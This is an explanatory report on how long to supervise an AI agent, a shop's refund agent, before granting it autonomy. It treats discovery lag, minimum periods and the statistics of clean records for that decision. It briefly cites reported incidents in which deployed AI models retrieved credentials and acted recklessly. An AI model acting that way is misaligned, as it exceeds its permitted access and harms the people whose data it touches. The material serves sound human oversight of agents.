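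The date that matters for promotion depends on who makes the decision. A developer that supervises its own agent can act as soon as it discovers a failure. Our refund shop probably rents its agent from a vendor. If the vendor finds that the same model has misbehaved at another customer, the shop won't know until the vendor tells it, so the vendor's delay adds to the shop's lag. In the Medicare case this delay added at least 29 days. OpenAI now promises to notify those affected at once, and its chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people early, even with incomplete information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A shop could ask for the same promise in its contract.

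The message then has to reach a person who acts on it. OpenAI emailed an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security team saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. The team began checking whether the vulnerability was real the following Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, five days after the email arrived.

It can take longer still to learn how serious a failure was. In an email of 10 September quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its statement of 28 September, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anthropic also revised its first judgement. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as intended.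 In the later assessment it attributed them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and wrote that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

A rule that blocks promotion only for critical incidents depends on how severe each incident is judged to be. The shop might record a mistaken payment of $40 as minor in the second week and learn in the seventh that it was one of sixty to the same fraudster. It should therefore be able to reclassify incidents later, and should assign each one to the period in which it happened, even if the agent has since been promoted. Otherwise an incident discovered after promotion would count against the agent's record at the higher level instead of the lower one.

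### Protection against an early decision

A four-week minimum allows time for different kinds of request to arrive, which a count of cases alone does not ensure. Suppose a batch of kettles has faulty lids and 250 customers request refunds on the same day. The agent correctly approves all 250, which takes it halfway to promotion under a rule that requires 500 cases. At four actions per refund, it has also filled AWS's window of fifty actions twenty times over. But all 250 requests posed the same problem, so the team hasn't seen how the agent handles others.

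The wait doesn't guarantee variety, since the kettles could still make up half of the cases a month later. A separate minimum for each type of request addresses variety more directly. AgentLair's daily cap on observations also limits the effect of a single busy day, but only in rules that count observations, while a minimum period gives some protection whatever else the rule measures.

Commercial pressure is harder to counter with better measurement, because the people under pressure often control the measurements. A manager who has promised savings by the end of the quarter can reclassify an incident as minor or decide that the difficult requests were out of scope. A team that checks the results every day can also end the observation on a good day. Each of these choices can seem reasonable to the person who makes it. A date leaves less room for interpretation, and an auditor can easily check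 whether four weeks have passed.

This protection is limited because an organisation that sets a date can also waive it, and a team in a hurry can start the observation period before the agent has any real work. The pressure may also build until the last day. Once everyone has planned for promotion on day 28, the minimum becomes the expected date, and anyone who wants to wait longer has to justify the delay. The shop can reduce this risk by not announcing a promotion date in advance and by giving the decision to somebody who doesn't benefit from the savings.

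The argument that a waiting period protects against rushing rests more on reasoning about incentives than on results. The healthcare IT team in the Cloud Security Alliance's example adopted the framework after a near miss with an automated process that had too many permissions. A team is unlikely to rush just after a near miss, so this example is a weak test of whether a fixed period restrains a team that wants to rush.

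### Promotion on evidence alone

Some developers reject the waiting period. *The Trust Flywheel*, a page from syzygysys, a vendor of software for controlling agents, states that an agent advances on evidence that it has shown competence, stayed within its limits and handled edge cases well, and that "time served" is no basis for trust. AWS and *Soei* set no minimum time either.

A good argument for this view is that an agent doesn't become more reliable by waiting, and close supervision takes a lot of time. If the clerk needs one minute for each of 300 requests a day, four weeks of approvals take 100 hours. syzygysys warns that an agent whose every action needs approval can take more of its operators' time than it saves, and that constant requests tire them. Tired reviewers miss more mistakes, so beyond some point a longer period at the second level could make the record less informative.

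For some agents, enough evidence makes a minimum period unnecessary. An agent that updates software libraries is one example, if automated tests check every change and reveal most mistakes within the hour. Its work does not vary with the day of the week or the point in the quarter. With a mean lag of one hour, the formula gives 96% of failures known after one day, about the same share as after four weeks with a mean lag of one day. If the organisation has fixed the required evidence in advance, and the decision-maker has nothing to gain from either outcome, another four weeks would add very little. This holds only for mistakes that the tests can catch. A change that passes every test but slowly corrupts data would take much longer to discover.

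The refund agent doesn't meet these conditions, because its failures surface late and its work changes with the calendar. But the shop could do without a fixed period if it were stricter about what counts as evidence. It could count a refund as correct only after the accounts have been reconciled, and require some of the refunds to come from a quarterly closing. If the agent starts on 1 July, it will have handled its 500th request by the evening of 2 July, but the shop can't count any of them until 31 July, one day after a 30-day minimum would have ended.

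## How many clean cases support a claim about failure rate

Suppose the shop waits for its accounts, and on 31 July it has 500 reconciled refunds with no mistakes. An agent that gets one refund in 500 wrong on average would still have a 37% chance of producing this record. But the record does make high failure rates implausible.

### From a clean record to an upper bound

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails on a case. If *p* is the same for every case and outcomes are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, this chance is 37% after 100 cases, 13% after 200 and just under 5% after 299. It is even lower for an agent that fails more often, so 299 clean cases support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

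For any confidence level *C*, the chance of a clean record must be no more than 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of cases:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

With *C* = 95% and *p* = 1%, this is −2.9957/−0.01005 = 298.1, so the shop needs 299 clean cases. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

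When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and *n* is close to 3/*p* at 95% confidence. The upper confidence bound after *n* clean cases is then about 3/*n*. This *rule of three* is common in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, recommends it for side effects that investigators looked for in a trial but did not find. The exact bound is 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*), but the difference matters only for short records. After 20 clean cases, the exact bound is 13.9%, and the rule of three gives 15%.

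The number of cases also depends on the confidence level, which somebody has to choose.

| Clean cases needed to show a failure rate below | 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Most fields use a confidence level of 95% or 99%, but Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND study of self-driving cars, *Driving to Safety*, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. A vendor that claims a failure rate below 1% after 69 clean cases may also be using 50%, so a buyer should ask for the confidence level too.

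Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the agent is good enough can be very different from 95%. Suppose nine in ten agents on the market fail on 1% of refunds and the tenth never fails. If the shop tried many agents and kept those with 299 clean refunds, about 31% of the agents it kept would be ones that fail on 1% of refunds. The probability that an agent is good enough therefore also depends on what the shop knew before the trial.

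### Clean weeks instead of clean cases

Some rules limit failures per unit of time. If *K* cases arrive each week, the expected number of failures per week is λ = *Kp*, and the chance of a clean record over *t* weeks is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very close to e^(−λ*t*) when *p* is small. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from the American space agency NASA, use this step to move from failures per input to failures per hour. The time needed is

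*t* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ,

or about 3/λ at 95% confidence.

The Cloud Security Alliance requires eight weeks without a critical incident before an agent may act alone. Eight clean weeks show that critical incidents happen less often than about 0.37 times a week, so an agent that causes one every 19 days on average would still have a small chance of producing the same record. An agent would need three clean years to show that it causes fewer than one critical incident a year.

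This calculation doesn't use the number of cases, but its result holds only for the level of traffic during the trial. If the shop gives the agent twice as many requests after promoting it and the failure rate per case stays the same, the agent will cause twice as many incidents a week.

### What the published minimums show

The bounds below assume no failures, which is the best case, since most of the published rules tolerate some. Two weeks is the shortest of the Alliance's periods. The rows for 20 and 5,000 cases a day include weekends. The other two rows are for the quiet shop and the busy shop, which are open for ten days in two weeks.

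| Minimum | Clean record | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stone, before an agent may click and type | 10 sessions | 26% per session |
| Sato | 20 sessions | 14% per session |
| AWS | 50 actions | 5.8% per action |
| Stone, before payments | 200 sessions | 1.5% per session |
| tianpan.co | 500 operations | 0.60% per operation |
| Two weeks, quiet shop | 20 cases | 14% per case |
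| Two weeks at 20 cases a day | 280 cases | 1.1% per case |
| Two weeks, busy shop | 3,000 cases | 0.10% per case |
| Two weeks at 5,000 cases a day | 70,000 cases | 0.004% per case |

Two weeks can therefore exclude a failure rate of one in 23,000 or fail to exclude one in eight, depending on the traffic.

A team also can't improve its evidence by counting smaller pieces of the same work, because the resulting bound applies only to the smaller piece. AWS's fifty actions give a bound of 5.8% per action, which is lower than the 14% per session from Sato's twenty sessions. But if a refund takes four actions, and any failed action spoils it, a failure rate of 5.8% per action means that 21% of refunds go wrong.

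Some rules allow too few cases to show that an agent meets the limits they set. The example on tianpan.co requires an error rate below 0.5% over at least 500 operations, but 500 clean operations only give an upper bound of 0.6%. Showing a rate below 0.5% would take 598. The Alliance requires accuracy above 99% before an agent acts alone, and showing that takes 299 clean cases. The quiet shop gets 80 cases in eight weeks, which would give an upper bound of 3.7% on the error rate if all were correct. It would need about 150 working days to reach 299.

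A team that sets a limit of 0.5% may only want to stop an agent with a visibly bad record, and fifty actions can be enough for that. But it is a mistake to later cite the promotion as proof that the agent's failure rate is below the limit.

### Records that contain failures

A record with a few failures can also support an upper bound, but it has to be longer. The calculation replaces the chance of no failures with the chance of *k* or fewer:

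P(at most *k* failures in *n* cases) = Σ (*n* choose *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

The record supports a failure rate below *p* with 95% confidence if this chance is 5% or less.

| Failures in the record | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

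The Alliance lets an agent move from recommending to acting after four weeks if people have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations. An agent with nine rejections out of 200 recommendations would pass, with an acceptance rate of 95.5%. But an agent with a true rejection rate of exactly 5% has a 45% chance of doing at least as well. To show with 95% confidence that its true acceptance rate is above 95%, an agent can have at most four rejections out of 200. At a true rejection rate of 5%, the chance of four or fewer rejections is 2.6%, while the chance of five or fewer is 6.2%.

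The gap between the observed rate and the bound shrinks as the record grows. Over 12,000 refunds, the busy shop's agent can get about 100 wrong and still show accuracy above 99% with 95% confidence. The Alliance's rule would allow 119 errors.

A trial that allows no failures needs the fewest cases, but it often rejects good agents. An agent that fails once in a thousand cases has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, yet its chance of completing 299 cases without a failure is only 74%. If the shop extends the trial to 473 cases and allows one failure, the agent's chance of passing rises to 92%, and with 628 cases and two failures it is 97%. In all three trials, an agent at the 1% limit passes no more than 5% of the time. The shop must decide whether the lower risk of rejecting a good agent justifies a longer trial.

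### Failures that nobody noticed

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients, so it doesn't account for how thorough the search was or how long it lasted.

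If people have found only a share *d* of failures by the time of the decision, *n* apparently clean cases count as about *d* × *n* clean cases. If failures take six weeks on average to discover, the shop knows of 45% of them at the end of an eight-week period. It would then need about 670 apparently clean cases from that period, instead of the 299 that would be enough if failures were discovered immediately. If the clerk can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, *d* is zero for that kind, and no number of cases supports a bound on its rate.

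The bound also applies to the mix of requests as a whole. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings*, the rule of three can be applied separately to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 12 of the shop's 300 clean refunds were disputed claims, the bound is 1% for all refunds but 22% for disputed claims. The record gives no bound for a kind of request that never came up.

### Cases that resemble each other

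The formula multiplies the chance of success once for each case, which is valid only if the cases are independent. The 250 refunds for kettles with faulty lids were not independent. If the agent was always going to get either all of them right or all of them wrong, the batch counts as one case. A record of 500 that includes these kettles then counts as 251, and the bound rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. If 300 clean cases consisted of 30 groups of ten near-identical requests, each counting as one case, the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

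In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) list several reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs often arrive together, as when a self-driving car enters bad weather and makes several mistakes in a row. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make further failures more likely. An agent that keeps notes on its earlier decisions could fail this way by treating a wrong refund as a precedent.

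Salako and Zhao's model adds one quantity, the probability *r* that a failure is directly followed by another. For the overall failure rate to be *p*, the chance of a failure after a success must be *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*). A clean record depends only on this smaller chance, so *n* clean cases count for roughly *n*(1 − *r*) independent ones. If half of all failures directly follow another, the shop needs 591 clean cases to show a rate below 1%. If nine tenths do, it needs 2,956.

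A clean record contains no information about *r*, because failures must occur before anyone can see how they cluster. This may explain why, in some of the same paper's scenarios, an assessor should have less confidence in a system that never failed than in one that failed a few times. A few isolated failures suggest that failures don't come in runs, whereas a perfect record leaves this open. Salako and Zhao also find scenarios in which assuming independence does no harm, so a team needn't discard every record with some correlation. It can count each obvious batch as a single case and then check whether enough cases remain.

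### Promotion at the first pass

A team that checks the record every day and promotes the agent the first time it passes gives a bad agent many chances to pass by luck. Suppose an agent with a true rejection rate of 5% makes 20 recommendations a day for ten days. If the team checks once, after all 200, and allows up to four rejections, the agent has a 2.6% chance of passing. If the team checks every evening and allows as many rejections as the formula permits at that point, the agent has a 9% chance of passing at least once. If the team checks after every recommendation, the chance is 12%. The chance keeps growing as long as the team keeps checking.

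A rule that restarts the count after each failure is worse. Suppose it requires 299 clean cases in a row. An agent with a 1% failure rate passes on about one attempt in twenty, but because attempts are unlimited, it is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,900 cases on average. The busy shop reaches that number on its seventh working day, so the rule delays the agent by about a week instead of excluding it. Rules based only on the latest actions, such as AWS's, have the same weakness unless the team also considers the earlier record.

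The simplest remedy is to check only once, on a date set in advance, and the last day of a minimum observation period works well for this. However, the team then can't stop early when an agent is clearly bad or clearly good. If the agent narrowly fails, extending the trial by two weeks and checking again brings the problem back.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets a team check the record after every case. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. After each case, it calculates how many times more probable the record would be under the acceptable rate than under the unacceptable one. It promotes the agent if this ratio is high enough, rejects it if the ratio is low enough, and otherwise keeps observing.

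Suppose the shop would be happy with 1% of recommendations rejected and would not accept 5%. It wants at most about a 5% chance of promoting an agent at the bad rate and a 10% chance of turning away one at the good rate. After *a* accepted and *k* rejected recommendations, the ratio is

(0.99/0.95)ᵃ × (0.01/0.05)ᵏ.

Wald's limits on the likelihood ratio for these error rates are 0.90/0.05 = 18 for promoting the agent and 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 for denying promotion. Each accepted recommendation multiplies the ratio by 1.042, and each rejected one divides it by five, so the agent needs about 39 acceptances to offset one rejection.

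| Rejected so far | Promote from this total, with one planned check | Promote from this total, checking after every case | Turn away if this many are rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 71 | – |
| 1 | 93 | 111 | – |
| 2 | 124 | 151 | 25 recommendations |
| 3 | 153 | 191 | 65 recommendations |
| 4 | 181 | 231 | 105 recommendations |

Checking continuously means the agent needs a somewhat longer record at every step, but most decisions come sooner. A single check with the same error rates always requires 153 recommendations, while Wald's test takes about 100 on average for an agent at the good rate and about 50 for one at the bad rate. The test still assumes that cases are independent and that errors are discovered immediately, so 71 accepted recommendations in a row on the first morning aren't enough reason for the busy shop to promote its agent.

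### Failure rates too low to show in operation

The required number of clean cases is inversely proportional to the acceptable failure rate. If the shop wants to show that its agent makes a four-figure payment to a fraudster less than once in 100,000 refunds, it needs about 300,000 refunds without such a payment. That would take the busy shop 1,000 working days, or four years, and the quiet one 600 years.

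Self-driving cars have this problem on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. They used a 95% confidence level throughout and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | To measure the cars' own rate to within 20% | To show a rate below the human one, if the cars are in truth 20% better |
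|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 11 billion miles, 500 years |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles, 2 months | 125 million miles, 5.7 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles, 1 month | 51 million miles, 2.3 years | 65 million miles, 3 years |

The 275 million miles follow from the zero-failure rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The distances in the last column also allow for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a 50% chance, 5 billion miles would be enough to detect an improvement in the death rate. Even these distances are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09.

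The years in the table depend on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. A vendor whose refund agent works in a thousand shops could likewise collect 300,000 refunds in days. But somebody has to allow such a large fleet onto the roads before the evidence exists, and Kalra concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report that the developer Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by then, about 7% of the 275 million.

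Two papers from 1993 had already reached the same conclusion for software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is

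*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After any clean period, the chance of another of the same length is therefore 50%. An agent with two clean weeks has a one in three chance of getting through the next four without a failure, and one with eight clean weeks has a 13% chance of getting through the next year. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

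A common requirement for a critical system on a civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The limit is this strict because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from the system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would have to be tested for more than a million years before a single failure could be expected, or for 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

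Reaching a very low failure rate takes a long time even when developers fix each failure as it appears. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between its 40th and 130th failure, while the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. The frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the progress of one experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet an aircraft-grade requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

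Systems that receive inputs slowly can be tested faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the time falls to 1.3 years. A refund desk also receives requests slowly, and a computer can generate them much faster than customers do. But someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing the answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation and the automatic marking can be trusted.

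The limit on what operation can show depends on the claim, the confidence level and how much testing someone can do. Neither the formula nor these papers set a fixed limit, and Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who attribute one to them, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. Overclaiming is still common. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the RAND calculation criticizes claims of great safety based on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

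When the evidence can't show that a system meets the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices: not to use the system, to use it with limited confidence, or to set a less strict requirement, at least at first, and defend it openly as an acceptable risk. The busy shop's two clean weeks support a failure rate below one in a thousand. If the owner wanted one in 100,000, somebody has to decide whether the shop can accept the risk that the rate is higher than that.

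## How earlier evidence and staged exposure shorten the wait

Besides the agent's two clean weeks, the owner of the busy shop has its results from a pre-release test on five hundred old requests, and the vendor may have results from other shops. The zero-failure rule ignores this earlier evidence, so an agent with an excellent history needs as many clean cases as one with no history. Using the evidence can reduce that number. The shop can also benefit before the trial ends by giving the agent a few refunds at first and more as its record grows.

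### Adding earlier evidence

A Bayesian assessor begins with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trial starts. As the cases come in, the assessor multiplies the probability of each rate by the chance that an agent with that rate would produce the observed record, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After *n* clean cases,

updated probability of *p* ∝ prior probability of *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

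An agent that fails on 5% of refunds has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 without a mistake, while one that fails on 0.1% has a 90% chance. Completing 100 refunds without a mistake therefore makes it much less likely that an agent has the 5% failure rate.

Test results and other shops' records are used to set the prior. They count for less than the shop's own cases because they come from different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example in which 1,000 clean traffic scenarios from one season replace only about 120 from another.

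Few people know enough to write down a complete prior, and the part they make up can decide the answer. Suppose earlier evidence makes the shop 80% confident that the agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the shop wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It still has to say what the rate would be if it were above 0.1%.

| Failure rate that gets the remaining 20% | Clean cases needed |
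|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 |
| 5% | 31 |
| Just above 1% | 173 |

All three priors fit what the shop knows. With the first, it is already certain before the trial begins that the rate is below 1%. With the second, a bad agent would fail so often that a short clean record nearly rules one out.

Standard priors don't solve this problem. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 298 clean cases, one fewer than the classical calculation. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, favours very low rates and requires about 190. Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn that such choices can add unjustified assumptions, and a record with few or no failures often provides too little evidence to outweigh them.

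### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the made-up part of the prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then assumes the worst about everything else. For a clean record, it works as follows:

1. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε. For the shop, θ is 80% and ε is 0.1%.
2. The assessor chooses the claim to support, here that the rate is below *p* = 1%.
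3. Among all the priors that agree with the stated belief, the assessor finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim. It puts θ exactly at ε, because the worst of the good agents is the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above *p*, because the best of the bad agents is the most likely to produce one.
4. The assessor updates this prior with the *n* clean cases.

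The confidence that remains is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For the shop, it rises from 80% to 86% after 50 clean cases, 91% after 100 and 95% after 173. Any other prior that fits the stated belief would give at least as much. Solving for *n* gives the number of clean cases needed for a confidence *C*:

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − θ)/((1 − *C*)θ)] / [ln(1 − ε) − ln(1 − *p*)].

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean cases for 95% confidence in a rate below 1% |
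|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

The classical calculation requires 299 clean cases, so the shop saves cases only if its prior confidence is above about 56%. It also saves nothing if the claim is close to ε. To show a rate below 0.15%, a shop with 80% prior confidence needs 3,113 clean cases, while the classical calculation requires 1,996. No number of clean cases can show that the rate is below 0.1%, because the shop stated no belief about rates that low.

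Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the death rate of self-driving cars. They suppose a company aims for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The claim is that the cars are at least as safe as humans, so *p* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With 90% prior confidence that the company has reached its goal, the numerator of the formula is ln(0.95 × 0.1/(0.05 × 0.9)) = 0.747 and the denominator is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸.

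| Method | Miles without a death, for 95% confidence | Time for 100 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 3.2 years |
| Classical, as in the RAND study | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 22 years |

A strong prior belief therefore reduces the required driving by three quarters. But 90% confidence that a new car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a lot to assume before the car has been on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them more thoroughly than the machine-learning parts.

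A failure changes the calculation sharply. The least favourable prior then gives a good agent the lowest possible failure rate, because such an agent would almost never have produced the failure. If the shop believes that no agent can fail less than once in a million refunds, a record with one failure needs about 1,070 cases to restore 95% confidence in a rate below 1%. With a limit of one in a billion, it needs about 1,760. The classical calculation requires 473. For cars, Zhao and colleagues consider a record with 43 deaths and the claim that the death rate is 20% below the human rate. The uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, and the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

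The least favourable prior also depends on the question. A prior that gives a conservative probability that the failure rate is below 1% can give too optimistic an estimate of the average failure rate, so the assessor has to find a new one for each question.

### Replacing one period with a schedule

A clean record can also justify more exposure before it is long enough to justify full autonomy. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives an example from aviation. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by then, while flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand. The tests can't show that a new aircraft type will stay safe for its whole life, but together with evidence from its development, they may support flying a small fleet for the first six months. A clean record over those months then supports flying a larger fleet for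 the next six.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this practice into a calculation called *confidence bootstrapping*. The assessor states the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives a lower bound on the chance that the system will operate for a further period without a mishap. The *confidence horizon* is the longest period for which this chance is high enough.

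Suppose the system has completed *T* clean cases and the next stage contains *kT* more. If the system does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that it would still have produced the clean record. The chance of a mishap in the next stage is then

(1 − *P*)(*x* − *x*¹⁺ᵏ) / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

The assessor doesn't know *x*, so they use the value that makes the chance of a mishap largest. With *P* = 90% and *k* = 3, that value is about 0.62, and the chance is 4.9%. The result doesn't depend on *T*, so the horizon is always a fixed multiple of the clean record.

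| Size of the next stage, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior belief needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, the prior belief has to be about as strong as the confidence it supports, because a short record is weak evidence about a period a hundred times as long.

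Bishop and colleagues sketch a schedule for test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month. The developer is 80% confident that the cars cause at most one accident per 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each new stage. An accident rate of one per 100 million km adds only about 1% to the risk over the first 100 car-months, so treating it as zero makes little difference. With these figures, each new stage can cover up to three times the accident-free driving so far (*k* = 3 in the paper's table). One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If they have no accidents, these 13 car-months support another 39, enough to run nine cars for 4.3 months.

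The refund shop could do the same with a narrower claim. Suppose its payment system refuses any payment above the agent's limit, and the shop is 90% confident that no fault in this check would let a four-figure sum through, for example in instalments. If the shop wants 95% confidence for each stage, *k* is again 3.

| Stage | Refunds the agent pays by itself | Working days | Clean refunds at the end | Size of the next stage |
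|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 a day | 5 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 30 a day | 5 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | 120 a day | 5 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 300 a day | 8 | 3,200 | 9,600 |

The agent handles all the refunds from the sixteenth working day. Under a fixed four-week minimum, it would handle none for twenty working days and then go straight to 300 a day. The schedule lets the shop benefit earlier and limits how much it can lose at each step. Only the first stage has no record to support it. Its risk of a critical incident can be as high as 10%, so the clerk might keep approving those fifty payments. The total risk across all stages stays below 10%, because no such incident can happen at any stage if the check has no fault.

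These dates assume the shop discovers incidents at once. If it finds them only at the monthly reconciliation, it can count a stage as clean only after the accounts close. The agent would then pay 50 refunds in the first month, 150 in the second, 600 in the third and 2,400 in the fourth, and handle all refunds from the fifth. Discovering incidents sooner would save the shop more time here than a stronger prior belief.

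A schedule must also allow for planned growth. In an example from Bishop and colleagues with *k* = 5, five vehicles for a restricted site run for 24 months without a mishap. If the fleet stayed that size, the horizon would be ten years. But the factory then starts to add ten vehicles a month, and the larger fleet completes the same amount of operation in about ten months. Adding three vehicles a month at first and ten a month after a year keeps the horizon above 15 months. If a fleet grows at a constant rate from the start, total operation rises with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is (√(*k* + 1) − 1) times the clean period. With *k* = 5, one clean year supports about a further year and a half.

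The calculation holds only if the later cases resemble the earlier ones. If the shop starts its agent on simple returns and adds disputed claims at the fourth stage, the 800 clean refunds don't support the expansion. The shop also has to add any calendar condition, such as working through a quarterly closing. And the method can't continue after a mishap, because a single one proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early operation, where a serious accident would be a strong warning sign anyway. They consider the method unsuitable for the later operation of ordinary self-driving cars, which will have some accidents even if they are acceptably safe.

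### Records that leave out the kind of failure

An assessor who makes pessimistic assumptions can still be too optimistic if the record lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, and others record only that the monitor failed.

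The study compares assessors who have detailed logs with assessors who have coarse ones. All start out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions. As long as the monitor has no failures, they all need to see the same number of decisions to reach 95% confidence, however detailed their logs are.

After one failure, the number of clean decisions needed to get back to 95% confidence depends heavily on how detailed the logs are. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. With coarse logs, about ten billion more restore the lost confidence. With detailed logs, it takes about ten trillion, a thousand times as many, and only if the assessor can rule out that either kind of failure is practically impossible. Otherwise, no number is enough.

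The detailed log lowers confidence in the monitor more than the coarse log does because it shows which kind of failure happened. If good monitors almost never intervene needlessly, a needless intervention is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good, and if they never do, it is proof. An assessor with a coarse log can't draw either conclusion, and so regains confidence too easily.

The refund shop's log would have the same gap if the clerk recorded corrections without noting whether the agent had wrongly paid or wrongly refused. Recording the type takes a few seconds. If the information is already lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest value. For two failures, the possible combinations are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

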